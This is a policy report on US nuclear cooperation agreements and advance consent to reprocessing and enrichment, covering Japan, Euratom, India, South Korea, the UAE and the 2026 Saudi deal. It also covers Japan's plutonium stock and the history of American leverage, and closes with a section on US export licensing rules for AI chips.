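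The end of *Chevron* makes less difference to the finding on risk. Section 131b(2) expressly leaves that finding to the judgement of the Secretaries of Energy and State, and courts still respect Congress's choice to give a decision to officials. A judge might decide independently whether "prior approval" can last 30 years, but would be much less willing to decide whether plutonium in Japan or Germany increased the risk of proliferation. The officials would still have to show that they had done the analysis.

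The government could also argue that Congress ratified advance consent by accepting it for so long, and Greenberg thinks this argument would probably succeed. After the 1988 Senate vote, Congress let the Euratom agreement take effect and did not amend the Act to prohibit such consents.

Relying on Congress's silence is somewhat circular. An agreement can take effect without a vote in favour only if it meets all nine requirements of Section 123a. If Greenberg is right about the requirements, the Japan and Euratom agreements did not meet them all and so needed such a vote. A court that treated silence as approval would be assuming part of what the government had to prove, namely that the agreements met the requirements.

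Even so, a judge would probably hesitate to overturn agreements that other governments and power companies have relied on for decades. The loss of *Chevron* weakens the legal defence of new advance consents more than that of existing ones. A future president could return to case-by-case consent in new agreements without a court ruling, because nothing in the Act requires the United States to give consent in advance.

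### Conditions first, approval later

In its opinion on Japan, GAO suggested an alternative already in the Act. Under Section 131a(3), the United States and a buyer can put the conditions for reprocessing in their agreement. The buyer still has to request approval to reprocess fuel, but American officials must try to decide faster, because the two governments have already settled the conditions.

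For example, the United States and Japan could have agreed in 1988 on the plants, the safeguards and the level of physical security. Before reprocessing each batch of spent fuel, Japan would have sent a request showing that it met these terms. The Energy Department would have checked the details, assessed the current risk and reported to Congress. If safeguards at the plant had deteriorated, or Japan had built up much more plutonium than it could use, US officials could have refused or asked for changes without declaring an emergency.

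GAO thought this would give Japan the predictability it needed and preserve a role for Congress and the public. The Senate committee had anticipated such agreements in 1977 and wanted them to be flexible enough for the United States to respond if its expectations about the buyer's intentions changed.

The buyer would have had less certainty than under advance consent. A power company could meet every condition and still be refused because of a change in government or an unrelated dispute. The faster procedure would also still require a notice in the Federal Register and a waiting period before Congress. The Act sets no deadline for the decision itself and says only that the United States will try to speed up its review "to the maximum extent feasible".

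## Who else has been given advance consent, and who has been refused?

Japan and Euratom received the widest advance consents, but other partners have advance consent too. India, China and Britain may reprocess US-obligated fuel at home, and Switzerland may send it to Euratom countries for reprocessing. South Korea has permission for a few early steps and must take any further steps to a joint commission. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026 that could lead to enrichment there.

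Outright refusals are hard to find. A partner without advance consent can still ask for approval case by case, as Australia did for its OPAL fuel in 2018 and 2025. American officials more often refuse during negotiations, when they leave a right out of the agreement or press the partner to give it up.

The table compares the main terms. The dates for agreements already in force come from Kerr and Nikitin.

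| Partner | What it may do | Where | Main conditions | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (in force 2008) | Reprocess US-obligated fuel | Two new Indian plants | IAEA safeguards, and American checks on physical security | Suspension for serious security threats. Runs to 2048, then renews every 10 years |
| South Korea (2015) | Examine used fuel and do the first step of pyroprocessing | Existing Korean laboratories | Joint commission considers anything further | Runs to 2035, then renews every 5 years |
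| China (2015) | Reprocess US-obligated fuel | Chinese plants open to IAEA safeguards | Peaceful use only | Runs to 2045, with no renewal terms |
| Britain (2020) | Reprocess US-obligated fuel | British plants | Largely as under Euratom | Runs to 2050, with no renewal terms |
| Switzerland (1998) | Send used fuel for reprocessing | Euratom countries | No reprocessing in Switzerland without further consent | Runs to June 2028, then renews every 5 years |
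| UAE (2009) | No enrichment or reprocessing | Anywhere on its territory | Stronger IAEA inspections before any American exports | United States may end cooperation and take back its goods if the UAE breaks the ban. Runs to 2039 |
| Saudi Arabia (signed 2026) | Nothing in advance, but enrichment is possible later | Sites under special safeguards | Two-year study, then written agreement | 30-year term once in force |

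### India

An agreement that took effect in December 2008 gave India consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel and any material produced with American fuel or equipment. India received this consent even though it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its 1974 nuclear explosion had led the United States to tighten its export law.

Before India could use this consent, it had to build a new national reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards and agree with the United States on procedures for running it. The two governments signed those procedures on 30 July 2010 as a subsequent arrangement covering two new plants. This resembles the approach GAO had suggested for Japan in that the conditions were settled first, but India does not have to ask again before reprocessing each batch.

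The 2010 arrangement also allows American officials to inspect the physical security of the new plants and receive information about it. This right is unusual because American teams could normally visit a foreign site only with the host's permission.

Under the arrangement, the United States or India can suspend reprocessing after consulting the other, but only if there is a serious threat to national security or to the physical security of a plant or its material. India, like Japan, may continue reprocessing until the United States decides to stop it.

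Congress gave itself more power over the consent granted to India than over ordinary reprocessing approvals, which require only a report to Congress and a 15-day wait. The law approving the India agreement gave Congress 30 days of session to block the 2010 arrangement with a joint resolution of disapproval, which it did not pass. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the administration must submit a new subsequent arrangement to Congress if India wants to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors at any further plant. Japan and Euratom can add a plant on their own territory by sending a notice.

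These terms have had little practical use so far. No American company has sold India a reactor since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. India also reprocesses fuel from its own reactors, and American consent rights do not apply to that fuel unless it contains US-obligated material. The 2010 arrangement can keep American-supplied fuel out of India's weapons programme but cannot limit the programme.

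### South Korea

South Korea wanted advance consent for both enrichment and pyroprocessing when it negotiated its current agreement. Pyroprocessing uses molten salt and electric current to separate used fuel. The plutonium comes out mixed with other heavy elements, so Korean researchers argued it was harder to use in a bomb than plutonium from an ordinary reprocessing plant. American officials came to treat pyroprocessing as a form of reprocessing, because a country with such a plant would need much less time to obtain pure plutonium.

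The two governments could not settle this before the old agreement was due to expire, so they extended it by two years. They had begun a ten-year joint study of pyroprocessing in 2011. The new agreement, which took effect in November 2015, gives advance consent for Korean laboratories to examine used fuel and carry out electroreduction. Electroreduction, the first step of pyroprocessing, turns used oxide fuel into metal and leaves the plutonium mixed with the uranium.

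A high-level joint commission considers anything further. It can also consider enrichment to less than 20 per cent, but South Korea cannot enrich US-obligated uranium unless both governments agree. South Korea can regularly make its case to the commission, but the United States can still refuse.

For ten years American officials opposed South Korea's use of the enrichment option. President Trump changed this policy after meeting President Lee Jae-myung in Gyeongju in October 2025. In a joint fact sheet that November, the United States supported a process leading to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea for peaceful purposes. The Arms Control Association reported that by September 2026 the two governments were negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme that would not involve American technology.

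The United States supports the process but has not consented to it. South Korea still needs a written agreement, and the Energy Department would have to approve the enrichment or reprocessing of US-obligated material under Section 131. The extra steps for reprocessing in Section 131b do not mention enrichment, so the department could probably approve Korean enrichment with a Federal Register notice and a 15-day wait, plus a proliferation assessment if any of the agencies saw a significant risk. Congress might have less formal review of a new Korean enrichment plant than of the transfer of a few Australian fuel assemblies to France.

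### China, Britain and Switzerland

China's 2015 agreement gives it advance consent to reprocess US-obligated fuel at plants open to IAEA safeguards. The timely warning test adds little for a country that already has nuclear weapons. China had them, as well as its own reprocessing technology, so the main American concern was to keep civil material out of military use.

Congress had been much more cautious about China's first agreement, in 1985. It passed a law barring export licences until the president certified that China would use American goods only for peaceful purposes. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and required a further certification. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and exports could begin that March. Congress can therefore accept an agreement and its consent terms but still attach conditions to the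 trade.

Britain needed its own agreement with the United States because it was leaving Euratom along with the European Union. The two governments signed one in 2018, and it took effect at the end of 2020. It largely kept the terms Britain had as a Euratom member, including advance consent to reprocess. Britain has had little use for that consent since Sellafield stopped reprocessing in 2022.

Switzerland's current agreement, in force since 1998, gave advance consent for shipments to Euratom countries. The Energy Department had previously examined such shipments from Beznau and Mühleberg one by one. Switzerland stopped exporting used fuel for reprocessing in 2006 and later banned reprocessing by law, so the advance consent now matters mainly for plutonium from earlier shipments.

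### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE agreement goes beyond a consent right, which covers only material with an American connection. The UAE promised not to have any enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory, whatever the origin of the material. If it breaks this promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of its material and equipment, along with any plutonium produced with them.

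The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin. This agreement with the IAEA gives inspectors more information and lets them investigate possible undeclared sites. Ordinary safeguards mostly cover the places and material a government has declared.

President Obama presented the agreement as a possible model for the region, and a State Department spokesman called it "the gold standard" in 2010. But in 2013 the administration decided not to require every partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Vietnam's 2014 agreement only stated in its preamble that Vietnam intended to buy its fuel on the international market. Of the 26 agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard, according to the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

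The UAE can ask to revise its agreement if another country in the region gets more favourable terms.

### Saudi Arabia

American and Saudi officials had discussed a nuclear cooperation agreement for more than a decade. The talks repeatedly stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept an Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it on 22 July. In *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the Department of Energy promised business worth billions of dollars and "high standards" of non-proliferation.

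#### Enrichment and reprocessing

The US-Saudi agreement includes the usual consent rights. Saudi Arabia may not retransfer American goods or reprocess used fuel without prior American approval, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). The foundation is a Washington research institute that opposes the agreement.

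Enrichment has its own procedure:

1. The two governments carry out a two-year study of enrichment and of conversion, which turns uranium into the gas that enrichment plants use.
2. If they then agree in writing, enrichment of material covered by the agreement may begin, at up to 5 per cent.
3. They must complete another study before raising the limit to 20 per cent.

The first study would begin when the agreement takes effect, so it could not finish before about the end of 2028. The United States can still refuse after the study, so Saudi Arabia has no advance consent to enrich. Menton points out, however, that agreements do not usually describe a route to enrichment in such detail, and that Saudi Arabia does not yet have a power reactor. Wright himself said there was no near-term reason to enrich in the country.

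FDD notes that enriching uranium to 3 to 5 per cent already takes most of the effort needed to reach the 90 per cent usual for weapons. A country with a stock of fuel at the 5 per cent limit, and the machines to enrich it further, could get to 90 per cent much faster than one starting from natural uranium.

The agreement would not allow the United States to share classified design information for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Press reports described a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the technology. The public text contains no such plan, but the Arms Control Association thinks two side letters that remain confidential may contain more detail.

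The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium on its own or with another supplier after ten years if the study did not support an American-built plant. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport 2026) repeats this report. If it is right, Saudi Arabia has accepted for ten years something like the promise the UAE made for the life of its agreement. After those ten years, US consent rights would not stop a Saudi plant that used only Saudi uranium and non-American machines.

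#### Inspections and export controls

A special safeguards agreement would replace the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors could visit covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. All enrichment and reprocessing under the 123 agreement would have to take place at these sites. The IAEA's board must approve the arrangement before cooperation can begin.

These inspections would make it harder to divert American material from a known plant. They would help much less in finding a secret one, because inspectors do not appear to gain the right to visit undeclared sites. Enrichment plants are a particular worry because they can be small and easy to hide. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

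The State Department's proliferation assessment also mentions that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export controls and rules for goods with both civil and military uses. The Saudi government can promise not to retransfer American equipment, but without such rules it would find that promise harder to enforce on companies.

#### Trump's condition

The day after the Saudi minister signed, Trump posted that the agreement "will be approved, but is totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords, through which several Arab countries recognised Israel. In the same post he promised "no enrichment of material", as Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal* (2026) reported. The agreement contains neither condition, and the administration sent it to Congress unchanged on 24 August.

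White House officials still say cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Saudi officials have avoided disputing this in public. A 123 agreement does not oblige the United States to sell anything, so Trump could enforce his condition by withholding exports, though a later president could just as easily drop the condition.

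#### In Congress

The lack of an Additional Protocol had already added a step. Under a 2019 law, the president must submit a report justifying the agreement at least 90 days before sending Congress a proliferation assessment for a new partner that has no such protocol. The administration sent that report in November 2025.

In September 2026, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block the agreement (Zengerle 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, Reuters). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October. On 1 December they expected a vote within days, but the resolution seemed unlikely to win majorities in both chambers (Zengerle 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Even if it did, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

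Some Republicans have doubts as well. Senator John Barrasso warned that the agreement could make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and Senator John Kennedy said he was not comfortable with it. But the administration submitted it as an ordinary agreement, so Congress does not have to vote for it. AGSI expected it to take effect later in December.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so the next Congress could make the agreement difficult to carry out. It could pass a law attaching conditions to exports, as Congress did for China in 1985, although Trump could veto that too. It could also use its control of the budget and question officials about the enrichment study and the confidential letters.

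### Is unequal treatment justified?

India tested nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and received consent to reprocess. The UAE joined the treaty, accepted stronger inspections and had to give up reprocessing. South Korea, another treaty member, usually compares itself with Japan, which has had advance consent since 1988. Governments in Seoul or Abu Dhabi may see these differences as a reward for having built the technology early or for being too important to refuse.

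The Atomic Energy Act does not require equal treatment. Alongside timely warning, the Senate committee listed factors such as a country's stability and security ties. These differ between countries, so a single rule would ignore some of the risk. Obama's officials took the same view in 2013 when they decided to consider each partner separately.

The US can also reasonably consider whether a country already has the technology to reprocess fuel. Britain, France, Japan, India and China could all reprocess before they received their present consents, and an American refusal would not have taken that ability away. A new plant in South Korea or the UAE would increase the number of countries able to separate plutonium.

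But this approach gives a country a reason to build a plant first and negotiate later. It also penalises countries that didn't build one because the United States asked them not to. The United States could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria for advance consent and applying them to allies as well. The criteria could include an Additional Protocol, a clear commercial need and a plan to keep plutonium stocks low.

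South Korea would meet such criteria fairly well. It has an Additional Protocol in force, and with more than 20 power reactors it clearly has a use for enriched uranium. The arguments against it concern its situation. In a 1992 declaration with North Korea, it promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, though North Korea broke the same promise long ago. Most South Koreans also regularly tell pollsters they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to be more careful about reprocessing than about low-level enrichment under inspection.

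Giving Saudi Arabia better terms than the UAE is much harder to justify. The UAE has working power reactors and an Additional Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has neither. Saudi leaders have also openly tied their nuclear plans to Iran's. If the United States sets its terms according to risk, Saudi Arabia should have received stricter ones.

Supporters of the Saudi agreement argue that the gold standard was never the normal American requirement, and Menton thinks they have a point, since only two agreements meet it. They also warn that Saudi Arabia could turn to Russia or China, which have historically asked for fewer assurances. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to work with approved suppliers, most of them probably American, and this could give the United States a closer view of the Saudi programme than it would have as an outsider.

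The argument about competitors is more convincing for reactors than for enrichment. Companies from Russia, China, France and South Korea have bid to build the first Saudi power reactors, but FDD points out that there is no public evidence that Russia or China offered Saudi Arabia enrichment technology. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. The United States may have made a concession on enrichment that no competitor was offering.

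The UAE may now ask for new terms, because Saudi Arabia's already look more favourable. Saudi Arabia has not received permission to enrich, but it has avoided both the permanent ban and the Additional Protocol that the UAE accepted. If the UAE used its revision clause successfully, Taiwan would be the only partner left under the gold standard.

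## Have consent rights changed what other countries did?

American consent rights delayed some of Japan's plans in the 1970s and changed the form in which it stores plutonium. They did not stop Japan or the Euratom countries from reprocessing. Japan now owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium. American officials have had to persuade it to reduce that stock because in 1988 the United States gave up its usual means of refusing consent to reprocessing.

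### The dispute over the Tokai plant

In 1977 Japan was about to start its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai-mura. Nearly all of Japan's enriched uranium came from the United States. Under the two countries' 1968 agreement, Japan could reprocess American material at home only after a "joint determination" that safeguards at the plant would be effective. *Study on the Effect of the U.S. Non-proliferation Policy* (Yamamura, Suda and colleagues, 2014), a history published by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, explains that both governments had understood this as a technical judgement. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the United States began to treat it as a political decision.

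President Carter wanted every country, including US allies, to stop reprocessing. The Japanese objected that West Germany, which also had no nuclear weapons, was already running a reprocessing plant. At the first round of talks, in April, American officials hoped to end this unequal treatment by getting the Euratom countries to stop too, but Euratom refused to negotiate. Carter's policy also met resistance in Congress and at a summit in London. By May, Japan was the country where his policy was most likely to succeed.

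The plant's designers had planned to separate pure plutonium. The Americans then asked Japan to use co-processing instead, which keeps some uranium mixed with the plutonium, so that anyone who wanted a bomb would need a further chemical step. Nobody had yet proved the method in practice.

American and Japanese engineers visited the plant that summer and compared 15 ways of running it. One of the cheaper co-processing options would have cost about $240 million and delayed fuel for two Japanese reactors by five years, and the operators could have cheaply switched back to producing pure plutonium. A more elaborate version, which left radioactive waste products in the plutonium to make it harder to steal, would have cost about $2.2 billion and delayed a demonstration reactor by 12 to 14 years. The two governments disagreed about how far Japan could reduce these costs and delays, but the American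 engineers accepted that co-processing had serious problems.

Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, warned Carter in July that a long dispute could damage relations with Japan. Carter asked for a compromise, though he still wanted Japan to commit to co-processing later. By the final round, which began on 29 August, the negotiators disagreed over only one word. The Americans wanted Japan to convert the plant after two years "unless" both governments agreed that co-processing was ineffective. Japan would convert it only "if" both agreed that co-processing was effective. If the two governments disagreed, Japan would have had to convert the plant only under the American wording. Carter accepted the Japanese wording just before the last session.

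Under the settlement, signed on 12 September 1977:

- Japan could run the plant as designed for two years and reprocess up to 99 tonnes of used fuel.
- For the same two years, it would not build a planned facility for turning plutonium solution into powder, or take major steps towards another reprocessing plant.
- It would put off any decision on using plutonium in ordinary power reactors for two years.
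- It would study co-processing and convert the plant if both governments agreed that the method was feasible and effective.

The plant started up ten days later. Japan gave up little with some of the concessions, since it had no commercial plans ready for plutonium in ordinary reactors. They were more useful to the Americans. When they tried to stop India from opening a reprocessing plant at Tarapur, they told India that even Japan was holding back.

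One change to Japan's reprocessing has lasted. Japanese researchers tested co-processing and found it too difficult to run reliably, but they developed a way to mix uranium with the plutonium at the end of the process, when the solution becomes powder. The US and Japanese governments approved a facility using this method in 1980. Japan's reprocessing plants still store their plutonium as mixed powder, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). The gain in security is small, because the IAEA gives mixed powder the same conversion time as pure plutonium oxide.

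Japan accepted real limits in the talks, so Yamamura and colleagues think it is too simple to celebrate the outcome as a victory over the United States, as some Japanese accounts do. Japan probably accepted those limits only because it needed American consent. But even with a legal right to refuse and almost complete control of Japan's fuel supply, the United States could not get a close ally to abandon a finished plant.

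### The break in trade with Euratom

The United States had much less influence over Euratom. The old agreement did not require US consent for reprocessing in Europe, and European companies had become nuclear suppliers themselves. The 1978 Act called for a new agreement, but formal negotiations did not begin until 1992 and took until May 1995.

The yearly presidential waivers, which excused the old Euratom agreement's failure to meet the 1978 standards, could not replace the agreement once it expired at midnight on 31 December 1995. The two sides had signed a new one in November, but Congress was still reviewing it. GAO reported in March 1996 that the gap had stopped exports of American nuclear material to Euratom. Japan also had to stop sending US-origin material to Euratom countries. The new agreement took effect on 12 April 1996.

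The two sides had already settled the terms, and the United States had not stopped the trade as a punishment. The approaching deadline may still have helped them to agree, because both had business to lose. The United States Enrichment Corporation, then government-owned, had $630 million in contracts at risk and hoped for another $1.8 billion, according to GAO. The European reprocessing plants had Japanese customers, and Japan sent Euratom about 4,700 tonnes of US-origin nuclear material for reprocessing between 1980 and 1994.

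Euratom accepted an American right of consent over reprocessing in Europe. In return, the United States immediately approved the existing plants and kept little power to withdraw that approval, so the Europeans could go on reprocessing much as before. At the end of 2024, Britain and France together held about 255 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, including material that belonged to Japan.

### Japan's stock since 1988

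Japan had planned to use its plutonium in breeder reactors. *Make US-Japanese nuclear cooperation stable again* (Gilinsky and Sokolski, 2018) points out that the breeder programme faltered while plants in Japan, Britain and France kept separating plutonium from Japanese fuel. By 2018 Japan had roughly 10 tonnes of plutonium at home and another 35 tonnes abroad. Gilinsky was one of the NRC commissioners who had questioned the 1978 approvals.

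Some of Carter's officials had warned, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, that Japan would separate far more plutonium than it could use as reactor fuel, and it did. Other senior officials wanted to let Japan reprocess American-supplied fuel, and the Reagan administration adopted their view.

In June 2018 American officials privately urged Japan to reduce its stock of plutonium. On 31 July the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government body, announced that Japan would do so. Reuters reported that pressure from the United States and China had influenced the decision. Other accounts gave much of the credit to Taro Kono, Japan's foreign minister.

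The stock has fallen only slightly since then. It was 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, the same as a year earlier, because Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium that year. Britain held 21.7 tonnes of it and France 12.8 tonnes. The other 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, enough for more than 1,200 bombs by the IAEA's 8-kilogram figure. The amount in Japan rose by 1.3 tonnes that year because fuel made in France arrived for the Takahama power station.

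The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects the stock to fall a little and then grow again. Its forecast uses Japanese fiscal years, which end on 31 March of the following calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Newly separated (tonnes) | Used in reactors (tonnes) | Stock at end of year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 44.4 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | up to 0.6 | 0.7 | up to 43.6 |
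| 2028 | up to 1.4 | 0 | up to 45.0 |

All the new plutonium would come from the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan. Its builders originally planned to finish it in 1997 (Takubo and von Hippel, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, 2023). They have postponed completion 27 times (Jiji Press, *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant*, 2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. In the spring, the local governor said completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insisted that the date had not changed. The plant was still unfinished in September (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

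If Rokkasho keeps to its schedule, it will separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). A companion factory would begin turning plutonium into fuel that year, starting with 2 tonnes. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission has asked the operators to balance supply and demand but accepts that the stockpile will grow for a time, because newly separated plutonium takes about four years to reach a power station as fuel.

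Delays at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant have limited Japan's plutonium stock more than American consent rights have. At its full design capacity, the plant could separate 6.6 tonnes a year, so ten years at that rate would have produced 66 tonnes, more than Japan's present stock. The United States gave its consent in 1988, but the plant's owner is still in lengthy exchanges with Japan's nuclear regulator.

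### Did 2018 restore American leverage?

The Japan agreement's initial 30-year term ended in July 2018. The agreement continues automatically, but either government can now end it with six months' notice. The United States no longer needs an extreme case to threaten Japan's advance consent, because ending the agreement would also put that consent at risk.

There are signs that the end of the agreement's fixed term worried Japan. Kono called nuclear cooperation with the United States "unstable" in June 2018, and Japan's pledge to cut the stock came in the month the agreement's first 30 years ended. But China was also pressing Japan, and Kono may have wanted the change anyway, so nobody can tell how much the end of the term contributed.

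Ending the whole agreement to stop one plant would also disrupt nuclear trade with a close ally and cost American companies business. Even if the Japanese government wanted to reduce the plutonium stock, it could not do so quickly. In February 2026 only four operating reactors, at three power stations, could burn plutonium fuel, and the power companies planned to use it at only one of those stations in fiscal 2026.

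Gilinsky and Sokolski want the United States to ask Japan openly to give up Rokkasho. They argue that breeders no longer provide a reason to separate plutonium and that Japan would save money by closing the plant. They also ask why American officials would have pressed Japan to reduce its plutonium stock if the stock had not increased the risk of proliferation. This is a fair challenge to the Reagan administration's 1987 forecast that 30 years of consent would not raise the risk significantly. But the officials could have been worried about terrorists stealing plutonium, or about the example Japan was setting for other countries, rather than about a Japanese bomb.

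The request to close Rokkasho would be easier to make before the plant opens. After that, Japan would have a working plant to defend, as it did in 1977, and this time it would already have American consent.

### Suspending consent and taking material back

It is unclear whether the United States has ever suspended an advance consent or formally demanded its material back. It seems very unlikely that it suspended Japan's consent before 2014. Yamamura and colleagues, reviewing the period up to then, write that the 1988 agreement ended major disputes with the United States over reprocessing, plutonium fuel and shipments to Europe. The United States has brought highly enriched uranium home, but through a programme that depended on the cooperation of the countries holding it.

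The right to take material back would be hard to use. Under the Euratom agreement, the United States would have to pay fair market value for whatever it took, plus the cost of removing it. Before suspending cooperation, it would have to consult Euratom about correcting the violation and consider whether the violation had been deliberate. It would also need the government that had broken its commitments to let American teams collect the material.

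A consent right may deter other countries even if it has never been used. If partners keep their promises partly because they could lose their supply, there will be no violations to punish and the right will seem to have no effect. But partners may also keep their promises for other reasons, and without a violation it is hard to tell whether the United States would cut off supply.

American influence after 1988 often came from outside these clauses. Members of Congress, some officials and private experts continued to oppose Japan's use of plutonium. According to Yamamura and colleagues, these critics helped turn international opinion against a shipment of plutonium from Europe in 1992 and 1993. They also influenced American decisions about joint research with Japan. None of this required the US government to suspend its consent.

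### Buyers with other suppliers

The usual explanation for weak American leverage is that buyers found other suppliers, which made an American cutoff less of a threat.

Until about the 1970s, Japan had almost nowhere to buy enriched uranium except the United States. The Europeans gradually needed less from the United States, partly because American technology and licences had helped several of them build their own nuclear industries. In fiscal years 1989 to 1993, the United States charged Japan $1.6 billion for enrichment services but Euratom only $168 million. American companies told GAO that both would turn to other suppliers if the Euratom agreement lapsed.

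These sales figures do not show how fast the American market share fell, but they are consistent with how the two partners behaved. Japan, the larger customer, accepted limits in 1977, while Euratom refused to negotiate. But the United States also had a legal right to approve reprocessing in Japan and not in Europe, so the difference in dependence may explain only part of the contrast.

American consent rights have lasted longer than American control of the nuclear fuel market. In 2014 more than 70 per cent of Japan's enriched uranium and plutonium was still US-obligated, meaning that it was subject to conditions in Japan's nuclear agreement with the United States. Because buyers can order new fuel elsewhere, the US threat to withhold supplies has weakened, but they still need American consent to reprocess or retransfer the US-obligated fuel they already have.

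The United States gave way over Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant because the technical alternative had failed and Carter needed Japan's help with other problems. Competition from other suppliers can't explain the decision, since the United States still supplied nearly all of Japan's enriched uranium. Europe had a largely independent nuclear industry before Congress passed the 1978 Act, so the Act can't have started Europe's move away from American suppliers. Strict controls may have sped up that move, as the Carter administration had feared.

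### The case for steady consent

Defenders of advance consent argue that it kept partners under American conditions. Japan and Euratom got terms they could plan around, and in return accepted American rules they might otherwise have avoided by buying elsewhere.

The 1988 agreement partly supports this argument. It added American controls on enrichment and physical security, and on plutonium that Japan produced in American reactors with fuel from other countries. The United States also gained a say in how inspectors would monitor future plants. Japan's acceptance made it easier to ask other partners for similar changes. The United States might not have won these terms if it had insisted on approving every batch of fuel.

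Japan's conduct since then has been good. It has published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994, in more detail than international guidelines require. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use during the previous year.

It is harder to show that American consent caused this. Japan must accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whatever the United States allows. China also has advance consent, but Japan's Cabinet Office lists China's 2024 plutonium holdings as "unreported" in its compilation of international figures. The yearly reports are voluntary, so China broke no promise to the United States, but having advance consent evidently did not lead it to be as open as Japan.

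US permission to reprocess does not always lead to a large stock of separated plutonium. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland have all had US consent for reprocessing in Europe, yet each held less than 50 kilograms at the end of 2024. Domestic decisions about cost, waste and nuclear power can matter more than what the United States permits.

The limits on Tokai and the mixed powder came directly from American negotiators. The effect of refusing consent is much harder to measure, because governments that expect a refusal may never ask. South Korea is the most likely example of lasting restraint. It has wanted to reprocess for years, but it has not received full American consent and has not built a commercial plant. However, it also relies on American military protection and promised in 1992 not to reprocess, so the consent right may not have been what held it back.

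Nobody knows what Japan would have done if the United States had refused advance consent in 1988. It might have separated less plutonium, or bought its fuel elsewhere and left the United States with less say over new material. Case-by-case consent would at least have let American officials ask, before each approval, when Japan expected to use the plutonium it already had.

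## What must a buyer of American AI chips ask permission for today?

A foreign company that owns American AI chips may need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell them, move them to another country or rent them out to a Chinese customer. The US also attaches conditions to exported nuclear fuel, but there the buyer's government has promised in a 123 agreement to ask permission. For chips, the US claims authority under its own regulations, wherever the chips are and whether or not the buyer's government agrees.

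The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the bureau control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

### One purchase and three later requests

Suppose a German cloud company buys 1,000 H200s, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. It can generally do this without a licence. It would need one for any of these later decisions:

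- It sells the chips to a Malaysian company and ships them there, which is a re-export.
- It sells them to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, which is an in-country transfer even though the chips never leave Germany.
- It keeps the chips and rents their computing power to a company in China, which gives that company remote access. This has required a licence only since 19 November 2026.

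Many of Nvidia's chips reach customers without passing through the United States, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. American regulations still apply under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule for advanced chips still applies to every destination. The nuclear agreements similarly cover plutonium produced with American fuel, but the buyer's government has agreed to this in writing.

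### Which sales need a licence?

The regulations rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

The licence requirement for advanced chips also depends on the destination. Exporters need a licence to sell them to China, to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to two other groups of countries that raise security concerns. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in one of those groups. In November 2026 the Bureau added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a higher risk there that chips would be diverted.

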